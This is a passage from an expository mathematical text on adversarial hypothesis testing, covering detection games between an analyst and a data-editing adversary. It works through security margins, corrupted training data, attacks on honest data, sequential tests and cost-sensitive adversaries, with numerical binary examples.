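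The correction k·log₂(n + 1)/n shrinks as n grows, so for long sequences the analyst in effect accepts the null when D(R||P) is below λ. The correction is 0.02 bits for a thousand binary symbols and 0.005 bits for a million pixels with 256 grey levels.

### The adversary's best reply

A rational analyst will play the dominant strategy, and the adversary can foresee this. The adversary's best reply is to edit the sequence so that the relative entropy between its new type and P is as small as the budget allows, because this edit will get the sequence accepted if any permitted edit can.

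How much an edit distorts the data depends only on how many symbols of each kind the adversary changes into each other kind, so the adversary only has to choose those numbers. With binary data and a fair null source, the adversary flips the more common symbol until both are equally frequent or the edits reach the distortion limit. For larger alphabets, Barni and Tondi give an efficient numerical procedure.

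The game is dominance solvable, meaning that only one pair of strategies remains once we discard the analyst's inferior strategies and then the adversary's inferior replies. This answers the complaint that players may not reach a Nash equilibrium, because each player here has only one rational choice. It also explains why the analyst, unlike the inspector in the toy game, need not randomise. Even if the adversary knows the acceptance region, the analyst could not have done better by choosing another.

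Neither strategy depends on Q. The false alarm limit alone determines the analyst's rule, and the adversary uses the actual sequence, the null source and the budget. This is convenient in forensics, where an analyst may know one camera well but not know what else could have produced the picture. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) point out in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* that, for long sequences, the rule is equivalent to a test Wassily Hoeffding designed without an adversary in mind. The analyst should therefore use the same rule whether or not there is an adversary, although an adversary changes how well it performs.

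Tondi and colleagues also found a dominant strategy for the adversary that works without knowing either source. The adversary lists all the tables that the budget allows, picks one at random, and then picks at random which symbols to change. Since the number of tables grows only polynomially with n, the chance of picking the best one does not shrink exponentially, and the error exponent is the same as for the best deliberate edit. In short sequences, though, a random pick can be much less likely to succeed than a deliberate one. With 1,000 binary symbols and up to 100 flips, there are 5,151 tables, and only one of them may succeed, so an adversary who knows the null source does better to use that knowledge.

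### When does the adversary win?

The analyst misses the edited sequence whenever the original has a type from which the adversary can reach the acceptance region. In the long run, those types form the set

Γ = {R : the adversary can turn R into some R′ with D(R′||P) ≤ λ at an average cost of at most Δ}.

The other source produces a type R with probability about 2^(−nD(R||Q)). There are only polynomially many types, so the most probable type in Γ determines the exponent of Γ's total probability. The missed detection exponent is therefore the smallest D(R||Q) over R in Γ.

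If Q is in Γ, the smallest value is zero, because the adversary can already make the source's typical output pass for the null source's. Barni and Tondi call Γ the indistinguishability region of the null source. As the amount of data grows, the probability of a missed detection falls exponentially for any source outside this region, but tends to 1 for a source well inside it.

Suppose the null source produces 1s with probability 0.5, the other source produces them with probability 0.8, and λ is 0.05 bits. The relative entropy between a sequence with a share r of 1s and the null source is

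1 + r·log₂ r + (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r),

which reaches 0.05 at r = 0.369 and r = 0.631. The analyst accepts the null when the share of 1s is between these values.

Without an adversary, a missed detection requires the other source, which typically produces 80% 1s, to produce at most 63.1%. The error exponent is the relative entropy between the type with 63.1% 1s and that source, which is 0.110 bits. If the adversary may flip 10% of the symbols, it can turn a sequence with 73.1% 1s into one with 63.1%, so the exponent falls to 0.020 bits. Once it may flip 16.9%, it can lower even a typical sequence to 63.1% 1s, and the exponent is zero.

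| Share of symbols the adversary may flip | Missed detection exponent, λ = 0.05 | Missed detection exponent, λ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.110 | 0.322 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 0.229 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.151 |
| 15% | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.041 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much of the damage at λ = 0.05 comes from the analyst's caution. With 1,000 symbols, that λ limits false alarms to 2^−50, or less than one in 10^15, which is far stricter than most purposes require. At this setting, the analyst accepts any sequence with between 36.9% and 63.1% 1s, and misses 99% of the edited sequences if the adversary may flip 20% of the symbols. Lowering λ to 0.005 narrows the accepted range to between 45.9% and 54.1%, which raises false alarms to about 0.9% but reduces missed detections to about 4 in a million.

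### The security margin

The first papers on the game fixed λ and examined only whether the missed detection exponent was positive. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, considered this lopsided because it requires a particular exponent for one error but any positive exponent for the other. They say the analyst wins if both error probabilities shrink exponentially at any rate, which means letting λ approach zero.

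To find out when this is possible, they use optimal transport, the theory of moving probability from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. The adversary's table of edits is a transport plan, and the cheapest plan that turns R into R′ costs W(R, R′), the Wasserstein distance, which this literature usually calls the earth mover distance. The indistinguishability region is then

Γ = {R : W(R, R′) ≤ Δ for some R′ with D(R′||P) ≤ λ}.

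As λ approaches zero, the acceptance region shrinks to P alone, and Γ shrinks to the set of distributions within distance Δ of P. The best missed detection exponent becomes

min D(R||Q), over all R with W(R, P) ≤ Δ.

With Δ = 0 this is D(P||Q), the exponent in the Chernoff-Stein lemma. As the budget Δ grows, the adversary can start from types that resemble Q more closely, and the exponent falls. It reaches zero when Δ equals W(P, Q), which Barni and Tondi call the security margin of the two sources. The analyst can make both errors shrink exponentially by choosing a small enough positive λ if and only if Δ is below this margin.

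In the binary example, the margin is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because the adversary has to turn 30% of the symbols from 1 to 0. When every change counts equally, the margin is always the total variation distance between the sources. Huber's total variation adversary needs only 0.15, half as much, because it also corrupts the data when the null is true.

The margin stays the same if the sources swap roles, provided that changing i to j adds as much distortion as changing j to i, but the exponents change. With 10% flips and λ close to zero, the exponent is 0.151 if the fair source is the null and 0.119 if the biased source is. The margin also stays the same when both players know the null source only from training data.

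Random noise does much less harm than an adversary who makes the same number of changes. If a faulty channel flips each symbol of the 0.8 source with probability 0.3, it turns some 0s into 1s as well, so the output still has 62% 1s, which the analyst can easily tell from 50% with enough data. In Barni and Tondi's example, the other source is fair, so no amount of random flipping changes its frequencies. They therefore distinguish the security of a test, which the margin measures, from its robustness to noise.

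A positive exponent may still be very small. Suppose the analyst wants both error probabilities to be about one in a million. This takes a little over 200 symbols without an adversary, and roughly 500 if the adversary flips 10% of them. If the adversary flips 29%, just under the margin, the analyst has to distinguish 50% 1s from 51%, which takes roughly 180,000 symbols.

### Measuring the size of an edit

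With more than two symbols, the margin depends on how we measure the size of a change. For example, suppose a picture has four grey levels, from 0 to 3. The null source produces each level with probability 0.25, and the other source produces levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

If every change costs the same, the margin is 0.2, and the adversary achieves it by turning 15% of the pixels from level 0 to level 3 and 5% from level 1 to level 2. If the cost is the number of levels a pixel moves, the margin is 0.5, and this plan still achieves it. But a change from black to white is easy to see. The adversary can produce the same share of pixels at each level, at the same cost, by moving half of the pixels up one level each: 15% from level 0, 20% from level 1 and 15% from level 2. If the cost is the square of the number of levels, this second plan costs 0.5 and the first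 costs 1.4.

To find the second plan, the adversary fills the null's lowest level with the darkest pixels, then fills the next level with the darkest of those that remain, and so on. Alan Hoffman showed in 1963 that this gives the minimum-cost plan for a wide class of cost functions, including every convex function of the distance moved. The procedure takes at most as many steps as the two sources have levels in total.

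Barni and Tondi show that the same plan also minimises the largest change to any single pixel. This matters in image forensics because a forger who wants the picture to look right may care more about the most visible change than the average change. Under a limit on the largest change, the margin in the four-level example is one grey level. The analyst's rule stays the same because it doesn't depend on what the adversary can do.

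For continuous data with squared distance as the cost, the margin has a simple formula whenever the two distributions have the same shape, as two normal distributions do:

(difference of the means)² + (difference of the standard deviations)².

In the normal example with means −1 and +1, the margin is 4. The adversary shifts every reading down by 2, or two standard deviations. For distributions with different shapes, the margin is at most the squared difference of the means plus the two variances.

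Barni and Tondi suggest two practical uses for the margin. In forensics, it measures how much a forger must distort pictures from one device before they pass for pictures from another. In intrusion detection, it measures how far intruders must depart from what they wanted to do in order to stay hidden. A large margin may make the attack pointless even if it succeeds.

### What does the analyst lose by ignoring the order?

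The solution depends on the limited-resources assumption, because the proof that the analyst's rule is dominant requires tests to accept or reject each type as a whole. Without the assumption, the analyst could reject a few suspicious sequences of an otherwise acceptable type, such as those in which all the 1s come first, with little effect on the false alarm rate. The argument that every permitted test must accept the same core of types would then fail.

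If nobody edits the data, the analyst loses nothing by ignoring the order of the symbols, because a source that draws them independently makes all orders of the same symbols equally likely. Barni and Tondi acknowledge that an edit may create dependence between symbols, in which case the order can matter. Suppose a lazy adversary has 1,000 symbols from the 0.8 source and flips the first 300 1s. The frequencies now look fair, so an analyst who checked only those would accept the sequence. But it opens with about 375 0s in a row, and the longest run of 0s in 1,000 fair tosses is usually about ten, so an analyst who also checked the order would catch the edit.

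A careful adversary can avoid leaving such a trace by choosing at random which 1s to flip. If the adversary flips each 1 with probability 3/8, the output of the 0.8 source becomes a sequence of independent fair tosses. This flips 30% of the tosses on average, so for long sequences a budget slightly above the security margin is almost always enough. No test can then tell the edited sequences from the null source's output. If the budget is below the margin, an analyst who uses only frequencies succeeds. The margin therefore doesn't depend on the limited-resources assumption.

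The exponents do not change either, if the adversary edits carefully. If the adversary moves each sequence to the best type within reach but picks the positions of the changes at random, all orders of the edited sequence are equally likely, just as they are under the null. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the frequencies, so the best test against this attack uses only the frequencies and perhaps a coin toss. Tondi and colleagues allow the analyst to randomise and find the same exponent as before.

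Barni and Tondi originally limited the adversary to deterministic rules, arguing that randomising would not confuse an analyst who has a dominant strategy. This is reasonable if the analyst ignores the order of the data, but the adversary has a good reason to randomise when the analyst can take that order into account.

These results assume that sources draw their symbols independently, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values. Changes scattered at random over a picture therefore look like noise, even if they make the overall frequencies perfect. An analyst who ignores the order of the pixels loses valuable evidence, and the margin calculated from grey-level frequencies can be far too low.

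Tondi and colleagues reply that they adopted the assumption mainly for simplicity and that the results extend easily to richer statistics, such as the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring symbols. The adversary would then have to match those as well. This is right in principle, because the number of possible frequency tables still grows only polynomially with n. But 256 grey levels form 65,536 pairs, and by the same crude count the correction to the analyst's threshold rises from 0.005 bits to about 1.3 bits for a picture with a million pixels. That is much larger than any λ in the examples above, so the guarantee for long sequences is of little use for a picture of ordinary size. In their book *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Binary Detection*, Barni and Tondi (2021) call their assumptions about the analyst's statistics limiting but reasonable. They also concede that precise statistical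 models of real data are hard to build, and expect the theory to be more useful for judging how much security a detector can offer than for direct application.

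## What changes with training data, attacks on honest data or unequal aims?

The sequence-editing game assumes that the analyst knows the null source exactly, that the adversary leaves honest data alone, and that the adversary gains whatever the analyst loses. Real cases often break at least one of these assumptions. A forensic analyst may know a camera only from some of its pictures, a forger may want to incriminate one camera as well as clear another, and an intruder may prefer an attack that takes little effort to one that is hard to detect.

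### Learning the null source from a sample

Barni and Tondi give the analyst a training sequence from the null source instead of the source's distribution. The training sequence is c times as long as the test sequence. The analyst again looks only at how often each symbol occurs, so the decision depends only on the type R of the test sequence and the type S of the training sequence. The null hypothesis is now that the same source produced both sequences.

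Since any source might be the null source, the analyst has to keep the false alarm probability below 2^(−λn) for all of them. The best test uses the generalised log likelihood ratio

h(R, S) = D(R||U) + c·D(S||U), where U = (R + cS)/(1 + c).

U is the type of the two sequences joined together. A source P produces the pair R and S with probability of about 2^(−n(D(R||P) + c·D(S||P))), which is highest when P equals U. So if U were the null source, rejecting a pair with h below λ would cause too many false alarms. Every permitted test must accept such pairs, apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows. Accepting only these pairs is again the analyst's dominant strategy, and the adversary's best reply is to edit the sequence to make h as small as the budget allows.

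This game favours the adversary more than the game with a known source, because h(R, S) is smaller than D(R||S) whenever R and S differ. The analyst must allow for a true source that lies between the two types, so the acceptance region grows. In the binary example with a fair null source and λ = 0.05, an analyst who knows the source accepts sequences with up to 63.1% 1s. With a typical training sequence of the same length as the test sequence, the limit rises to 68.2%. An adversary whose source produces 80% 1s then has to flip only 11.8% of the symbols, instead of 16.9%.

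More training data reduce this advantage. If the training sequence is ten times as long as the test sequence, the analyst accepts sequences with up to 63.7% 1s, and as the ratio c grows further, the test approaches the one for a known source. If the training sequence is less than about a fifth as long as the test sequence, the analyst accepts even the typical, unedited output of the 80% source, because so little training data leaves no other way to meet the false alarm limit.

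The security margin is still 30% flips, but the missed detection exponent is lower than for a known source, since an unrepresentative training sequence can also help the adversary. The exponent is

min over S of [c·D(S||P) + min D(R||Q)],

where the inner minimum covers every type R that the adversary can edit into one the analyst accepts, given S. The most likely way to miss an attack combines a training sequence that leans a little towards the other source with a test sequence that leans a little towards the null. With λ close to zero and c = 1, the exponent without any edits falls from 0.322 to 0.152 bits. If the adversary may flip 10% of the symbols, it falls from 0.151 to 0.068, so the analyst needs more than twice as much test data, plus the training data.

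These figures are for an adversary who has seen the analyst's training sequence. An adversary with a separate sample from the same source doesn't know exactly which sequences the analyst will accept. Barni and Tondi consider an adversary who treats this sample as if it were the analyst's. With enough data, both samples come close to the true source, so the attack works for the same sources and the indistinguishability region doesn't change. It also stays the same if the samples differ in length or if the adversary has only part of the analyst's sample.

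Outside that region, the exponent may be higher if the analyst's sample is secret, but Barni and Tondi give only bounds on it. Secrecy doesn't help the analyst in the example with 10% flips. In the most likely missed detection, the analyst's sample has about 61.5% 1s and the sequence from the other source has about 71.5%. An adversary whose own sample has the typical 50% will flip as many 1s as the budget allows, which brings the sequence to 61.5%, so the exponent is still 0.068 bits. Secrecy can help only if the best edit depends on the details of the analyst's sample, as it may with more than two symbols.

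Tondi and colleagues mention a further version, in which the adversary also corrupts part of the analyst's training data. In the binary example, suppose the adversary may change 10% of a training sequence from the fair source, and turns 0s into 1s until the sequence contains 60% 1s. An analyst who trusts this sequence will accept test sequences with about 60% 1s, so the adversary has to flip 20% of the symbols in the test sequence instead of 30%.

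Knowing about the corruption doesn't necessarily help. A training sequence with 60% 1s could also have come from a null source with 70% 1s, if the adversary had lowered the share of 1s instead of raising it. An analyst who must limit false alarms in that case too has to accept a test sequence with 70% 1s, so the adversary needs to flip only 10%. If the analyst is sure that nobody tampers with the training data when the null is true, the adversary again needs to flip 20%.

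### Attacks on honest data

The last example involves an adversary who interferes when the null is true. Tondi and colleagues study such interference with the test sequence itself. Someone might remove one camera's fingerprint from a picture and implant another's. An intruder might disguise harmful network traffic, or send harmless traffic that sets off so many alarms that the detection system becomes useless.

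The adversary now has two distortion budgets, Δ₀ for sequences from the null source and Δ₁ for sequences from the other source. Both error probabilities depend on the attack, so the analyst can no longer meet a false alarm limit by looking at the null source alone. Tondi and colleagues solve two versions of the game. In the Neyman-Pearson version, the analyst must keep the false alarm probability below 2^(−λn) for every permitted attack, and the payoff is the probability of missed detection. In the Bayesian version there is no limit, and the payoff is

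Pr(missed detection) + 2^(an)·Pr(false alarm),

where the constant a sets how much more a false alarm counts. With a = 0, both errors count equally.

The same attack is best in both versions against any test that depends only on symbol frequencies. It is the random attack from the previous section, with a random table of edits and random positions. No other attack does much better. Given any other attack, we can shuffle the sequence before applying it and undo the shuffle afterwards, and it succeeds just as often because the test ignores order. Averaging over all shuffles makes all edits with the same table equally likely, so the attack is only a way of choosing a table, and a random choice already achieves the best exponent.

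If the two budgets are equal, the adversary can use this attack without knowing which hypothesis is true.

The analyst's best test in the Neyman-Pearson version tries to undo the attack. Write D_Δ(R||P) for the smallest relative entropy D(R′||P) over all types R′ within transport distance Δ of R. The analyst accepts the null, in effect, when D_Δ₀(R||P) is below λ, meaning that an acceptable sequence could have turned into the observed one within the budget Δ₀. This strategy is dominant too, so the game has a dominant equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best whatever the other does. The missed detection exponent is

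min D_Δ₁(R||Q), over all R with D_Δ₀(R||P) ≤ λ.

When the distortion measure is a metric, as it is if every change counts equally, this exponent equals the one for an adversary who edits only under the alternative with a budget of Δ₀ + Δ₁. In the binary example with λ = 0.05, suppose the adversary may flip 5% of the symbols under each hypothesis. The analyst then has to accept sequences with up to 68.1% 1s instead of 63.1%, and the adversary can bring a sequence with 73.1% 1s down to that limit. The exponent is 0.020 bits, the same as if the adversary could flip 10% under the alternative alone.

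The adversary doesn't have to attack honest data to get this benefit. The analyst's test must meet the false alarm limit even if there is an attack, so the possibility of one widens the acceptance region. In this version of the game, the adversary's actions when the null is true don't affect the payoff.

In the Bayesian version, the analyst rejects the null when

D_Δ₀(R||P) − D_Δ₁(R||Q) > a.

This rule compares how well each source explains the data after allowing for the best permitted edits. It is the best reply to the random attack but not to every attack, so the equilibrium is weaker than in the Neyman-Pearson version. That hardly matters to an analyst who expects a competent adversary, because the random attack is the adversary's dominant strategy.

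With a = 0, the exponent of the total error is the smallest value, over all types R, of the larger of D_Δ₀(R||P) and D_Δ₁(R||Q). Without an adversary, this is the Chernoff information, the best exponent for the sum of the two errors. In the binary example it is 0.076 bits, and it drops to 0.034 if the adversary may flip 5% of the symbols under each hypothesis. The cut-off barely moves, from 66.1% to 65.9% 1s, because the two attacks shift the share of 1s in opposite directions almost symmetrically. To reach the same total error as without an adversary, the analyst can do little except collect more than twice as much data.

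Both versions have the same indistinguishability region. If the distortion measure is a metric, the analyst can make both error probabilities shrink exponentially if and only if Δ₀ + Δ₁ is less than W(P, Q), the security margin of the one-sided game. How the adversary splits this total between the hypotheses doesn't matter. In the binary example, flipping 15% of the bits under each hypothesis is enough to make both sources produce 65% 1s.

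The division matters for other distortion measures. Suppose the two sources produce the same picture statistics except that one is two grey levels brighter, and distortion is the square of the number of levels a pixel moves. To make the sources indistinguishable, an adversary who can edit only the brighter source's pictures has to darken every pixel by two levels, a distortion of 4 per pixel. One who can edit both can darken the brighter pictures by one level and brighten the darker ones by one level, a distortion of 1 per pixel under each hypothesis. For squared distance, Tondi and colleagues prove that the sources remain distinguishable whenever (√Δ₀ + √Δ₁)² is less than W(P, Q), and both attacks in this example reach that limit exactly.

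*Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022) reports that Jin and Lai solved a minimax version of the two-sided problem for finite samples, so an exact saddle point doesn't always require the long-sequence limit.

### More hypotheses and a flexible sample size

Pan and colleagues also let the adversary act under every hypothesis, but their analyst chooses among any number of known sources and decides when to stop collecting data. Under each hypothesis, the adversary passes every observation through the same random filter, which changes the source's distribution by at most a distance Δ. The analyst wants to decide quickly and the adversary wants to delay the decision, but the analyst must keep the probability of rejecting the true hypothesis below α under every permitted attack.

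After n observations, the analyst calculates, for each hypothesis, the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from the nearest distribution the adversary could have produced. The analyst rejects a hypothesis once this distance exceeds log₂(1/α)/n plus a small correction, and accepts a hypothesis when it is the only one left. Under each hypothesis, the adversary's best strategy is to pick the permitted distribution closest to any permitted distribution of a rival hypothesis. As α approaches zero, the expected number of observations approaches log₂(1/α) divided by the relative entropy between those two distributions.

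In the binary example, suppose the adversary may shift the share of 1s by 5 percentage points. The two sources' shares become 55% and 75%. For α of one in a million, the formula then gives about 147 observations if the null is true and 161 if the alternative is true, compared with 62 and 72 without an adversary. By a similar estimate, a test with a fixed sample size would need about 610 observations against the same attack.

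The payoff in this game is a weighted sum over the hypotheses, but the equilibrium doesn't depend on the weights because the adversary can minimize each term separately. With three or more hypotheses, there is usually no choice of distributions that is worst in every respect. But when α is very small, almost all the time goes into ruling out the nearest rival, so only one confusion matters under each hypothesis. The adversary also has to fix the filters in advance, so it can't adjust them to the current evidence.

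An adversary who doesn't know which hypothesis is true must use the same filter for all of them. For two hypotheses, Pan and colleagues show that the analyst does at least as well as against an adversary who knows, but they leave a gap between their upper and lower bounds and did not find an equilibrium. In some cases, the adversary does just as well without knowing. For example, a single filter that turns 0s into 1s 21.7% of the time and 1s into 0s 11.7% of the time changes the share of 1s from 50% to 55% under one hypothesis and from 80% to 75% under the other, just as two separate filters would. This is possible because the limit applies to the change in the distribution, not to the number of altered symbols.

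Pan and colleagues tried the test on images of handwritten 1s and 4s, reduced to black and white pixels. About 9% of the pixels are white in the 1s and 15% in the 4s. As α shrank, the ratio of log(1/α) to the average stopping time approached the theoretical value. This confirms the calculation, but we learn little about image recognition from it, because the test treats pixels as independent draws and distinguishes a 1 from a 4 only by the share of white pixels.

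### An adversary with costs

The games so far are zero-sum. In practice, an attack may require money or effort, or the adversary may have to make it less useful, as when spammers tone down a message so much that it no longer sells their product. A false alarm about an innocent user also hurts the analyst without benefiting the adversary. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) therefore gives the two players separate payoffs.

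Their adversary chooses a distribution instead of editing a sequence. An ordinary user produces n independent observations from a known distribution P. An adversary picks a distribution q from a permitted set, pays cost(q), and produces n independent observations from q. The adversary's payoff is

Pr(missed detection) − cost(q),

so a cost of 0.1 is worth paying only if it raises the chance of escaping detection by more than 10 percentage points. The analyst wants to minimise

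Pr(missed detection) + w·Pr(false alarm),

where the weight w reflects how common attacks are and how serious each kind of error is.

The payoffs don't add up to zero, but the game has the same equilibria as one that does. The false alarm term doesn't depend on q, so adding it to the adversary's payoff changes none of the adversary's choices. In the same way, subtracting cost(q) from the analyst's losses changes none of the analyst's choices. Both players then care about the single quantity

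Pr(missed detection) + w·Pr(false alarm) − cost(q),

which the adversary maximises and the analyst minimises. Yasodharan and Loiseau use this equivalence in their proofs and simulations.

The players may have to randomise. Suppose ordinary users toss a fair coin and the adversary may use any coin with a heads probability between 70% and 90%. The adversary's penalty is the coin's distance from 80%, so a 70% coin carries a penalty of 0.1. With 200 tosses and equal weights, the best test against the 80% coin rejects the null at 133 heads or more. But a 70% coin goes undetected by that test with probability of about 0.12, which exceeds its penalty, so the adversary would switch to it. The analyst would then lower the cut-off, which would make the 80% coin attractive again, so neither player can settle on a single choice.

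By a theorem of Irving Glicksberg, an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists here, because both strategy sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs vary continuously. At equilibrium, the analyst uses a likelihood ratio test against the adversary's mixture of distributions. Observations from that mixture all come from the same randomly chosen coin, so they are not independent, and the analyst can't just multiply the ratios for single tosses.

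The randomisation disappears as the sample grows. With 250 tosses, the best cut-off against the 80% coin is 166 heads. A 70% coin escapes detection just under 10% of the time, which is no longer often enough to make up for its cost. In the simulations, the 80% coin and this cut-off were best replies to each other. If the cost is instead the square of the distance from 80%, the cost of a 70% coin is only 0.01. Yasodharan and Loiseau found no such pair of best replies under this cost at 700 tosses, but found one at 800.

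They prove that in large samples the adversary's strategy concentrates on the cheapest attack, provided no other attack is equally cheap. With enough data, a good test catches nearly every attack, so the adversary gains little from disguise and does better to minimize costs. The error exponent is then the same as in an ordinary test of P against the cheapest attack. In the coin example this is about 0.08 bits, and the simulated exponents approached that value as the number of tosses rose to 300. If the analyst has a fixed limit on false alarms instead of a weight, the exponent is D(P||q*), where q* is the cheapest attack, as in the Chernoff-Stein lemma.

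The result about exponents also requires that the best test against the cheapest attack detect every other permitted attack, given enough data. Suppose the adversary may use any coin that lands heads 60% to 90% of the time, and the 90% coin is the cheapest. The best cut-off between a fair coin and a 90% coin is about 73% heads, so a 60% coin would pass as fair almost every time. The adversary would then pay more to use the 60% coin, so the analyst has to lower the cut-off.

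Yasodharan and Loiseau simulated this case with up to 400 tosses. The exponent was about 0.046 bits when the cost was three times the distance from 90%, 0.033 when it was twice the distance, and 0.016 when it was the squared distance. All three are far below the 0.16 bits for a test against the 90% coin alone. They read the three simulated exponents as approximate limits, but 400 tosses are too few for that. In each case the analyst has to make a 60% coin unprofitable by keeping the cut-off within a few standard deviations of 60%. The standard deviation of the share of heads shrinks as the sample grows, so the cut-off approaches 60% for all three costs. The exponent then approaches 0.029 bits, the relative entropy between a 60% coin and a fair one.

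A purely hostile adversary, who ignores costs, would always use the 60% coin and hold the exponent to 0.007 bits. Costs therefore multiply the exponent by about four, even when the cheapest attack doesn't determine the outcome. The size of the cost affects how soon the analyst benefits but not the limit, as long as the 60% coin costs more than the cheapest one by less than 1, the most that an attack can gain.

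### When is it safe to assume the worst?

An analyst who doesn't know the adversary's costs can ignore them and use the minimax test. With 250 tosses and coins from 70% to 90%, this means preparing for the 70% coin, which is the hardest to tell from a fair one, and rejecting at 151 heads or more. The equilibrium test from the previous example rejects at 166 or more.

| | Equilibrium test | Minimax test |
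|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 166 heads | 151 heads |
| False alarms | 1 in 8 million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Missed detections, 80% coin | 1 in 6 million | less than 1 in a trillion |
| Missed detections, 70% coin | 9.6% | 5 in 10,000 |

If the adversary does care about costs, the minimax test raises thousands of times more false alarms than necessary. Based on the exponents, bringing both error rates down to about one in a million would take roughly 650 tosses with the minimax test and 260 with the equilibrium test. But if the analyst has misjudged the adversary, the equilibrium test misses almost one attack in ten.

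The equilibrium test still offers a guarantee, though a weaker one. Because it is a saddle-point strategy in the equivalent zero-sum game, its total weighted error against any attack q is at most the value of that game plus cost(q). The value is close to zero at 250 tosses, so the guarantee allows errors of up to about 10% against the 70% coin. The guarantee allows the most error against attacks that the analyst believes have a high cost, so overestimating a cost is dangerous. Yasodharan and Loiseau argue that analysts can estimate costs to some extent in areas such as image forensics and biometrics. Those estimates may be good enough to predict what a typical forger will do, but a determined one may value success far more than the analyst assumes.

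For some problems, the same test is best whatever the adversary's aims. When the analyst has a fixed false alarm limit and every permitted coin favours heads, the most powerful test rejects when the number of heads is high enough, and the limit alone determines the cut-off. The adversary's costs then affect only the forecast of missed detections. Yasodharan and Loiseau simulated coins with a 70% to 80% chance of heads and a false alarm limit of 10%, where the 80% coin had the lowest cost. The missed detection exponent approached 0.322 bits, whereas a minimax analysis of the same test predicts 0.126. With a much flatter cost function, the adversary avoided the 80% coin until the samples were far larger. In the one-sided editing games with known sources or uncorrupted training data, the analyst also has a dominant rule that doesn't depend on the adversary's aims.

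Assuming a hostile adversary is more wasteful when the analyst must guard against attacks that nobody wants to make. An intruder who only wants to stay hidden, for example, gains nothing from false alarms. In the binary editing game with λ = 0.05, an adversary who may flip 5% of the symbols under the alternative limits the exponent to 0.057 bits. If the analyst also guards against 5% flips in honest data, the exponent falls to 0.020 bits, and the data needed for a missed detection probability of one in a million rise from roughly 350 symbols to 1,000. Collecting the extra data is reasonable if someone may want to frame an innocent camera or flood a detector with alarms, but otherwise the added protection has no benefit.

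According to Pan and colleagues, Zhang and Zou extend the game with separate costs to tests whose stopping time isn't fixed in advance. They first guess the adversary's strategy and then design the analyst's test around it. Pan and colleagues add that this method doesn't carry over to games where the adversary is active under every hypothesis. In those games, a change in the attack on one source can alter the best attack on another.

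## Does it help the adversary to watch the data as they arrive?

The adversaries in the previous section edited a finished sequence or fixed their distributions in advance. Brandão and colleagues study an adversary who sees all earlier outcomes before choosing the distribution of the next one. In their model, each hypothesis has a closed, convex set of permitted distributions over finitely many outcomes, where convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The error probabilities are now the highest that any such strategy can cause.

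Watching the data can help the adversary when there are few observations. Suppose each observation is a score of 0, 1 or 2. Under the null, the score is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. Under the alternative, the adversary may use any distribution with a mean of at least 0.9. The analyst sees two scores and rejects the null if they add up to 2 or more, which gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

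An adversary who plans both draws in advance can keep the total below 2 with probability at most 55%. One way to achieve this is to make the first score 0 or 2, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the second 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary who sees the first score before choosing the second distribution can do better by starting with the 0-or-1 distribution. If the first score is 0, using that distribution again always keeps the total below 2. If the first score is 1, the adversary switches to the 0-or-2 distribution, which keeps the total below 2 with probability 55%. The probability of a missed detection rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 59.5%.

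### Only the closest pair matters in the long run

Brandão and colleagues prove that this advantage does not affect the error exponent. If the analyst caps the false alarm probability, the best exponent for missed detections is

min D(P||Q), over all P in the null's set and Q in the alternative's set,

provided this minimum is finite. The adversary can hold the analyst to this exponent without looking at the data, by using the closest pair of distributions every time. For Huber's sets, dominance already showed that watching gains nothing at any sample size. The new theorem gives up the exact result for small samples, but it covers every convex set, including relative entropy balls, which have no least favourable pair.

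Let P* and Q* be the closest pair. The analyst uses the ordinary test for these two distributions and accepts the null when the log-likelihood ratio of P* to Q* averages at least D(P*||Q*) − δ bits per observation, for a small δ.

To limit false alarms, the proof needs the evidence for the null to build up fast enough whichever distributions the adversary picks. It uses the Pythagorean inequality for relative entropy: for any P′ in the null's set,

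D(P′||Q*) ≥ D(P′||P*) + D(P*||Q*).

The name comes from geometry, where the squares of distances obey the same inequality if P* is the point of a convex set nearest to Q*. Subtracting D(P′||P*) from both sides gives

Σ P′(x) log₂ (P*(x)/Q*(x)) ≥ D(P*||Q*).

So whatever has happened before, the next observation supplies on average at least D(P*||Q*) bits for the null. The deviations of the actual amounts from their averages are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given the past. If no observation supplies more than m bits in either direction, the probability that the total after n observations falls short of nD(P*||Q*) by δn bits is at most 4m²/(δ²n), which tends to zero as n grows.

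For missed detections, imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and stakes all of it in every round. An outcome x multiplies the fortune by P*(x)/Q*(x). If the data come from Q*, the game is fair, since the average multiplier is exactly 1. No other distribution Q′ in the alternative's set makes it favourable to the gambler:

Σ Q′(x)·P*(x)/Q*(x) ≤ 1.

The gambler's fortune is therefore a supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. The expected fortune after n rounds is at most 1, however the adversary reacts to the outcomes. The analyst wrongly accepts the null only if the fortune reaches 2^(n(D(P*||Q*) − δ)). A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches that level with probability at most 2^(−n(D(P*||Q*) − δ)). Apart from δ, the exponent in this bound is the one in the theorem.

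Both inequalities depend on convexity. To prove the second, we mix a little of Q′ into Q*. The mixture stays in the set because the set is convex, and no distribution in the set is closer to P* than Q* is, so the relative entropy cannot fall. Its derivative at Q* in the direction of Q′ is therefore at least zero, which gives the inequality. We prove the first in the same way, by mixing a little of P′ into P*.

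The earlier example of a fair coin against a coin with heads probability 1/3 or 2/3 shows why convexity is needed. The relative entropy from the fair coin to either biased coin is 0.085 bits, but the true exponent is zero because an even mixture of the two biased coins is a fair coin. If the analyst takes the 1/3 coin as Q*, the multiplier is 1.5 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The 2/3 coin then gives an average multiplier of 1.25, so the gambler's expected fortune grows by 25% per toss instead of staying at or below 1.

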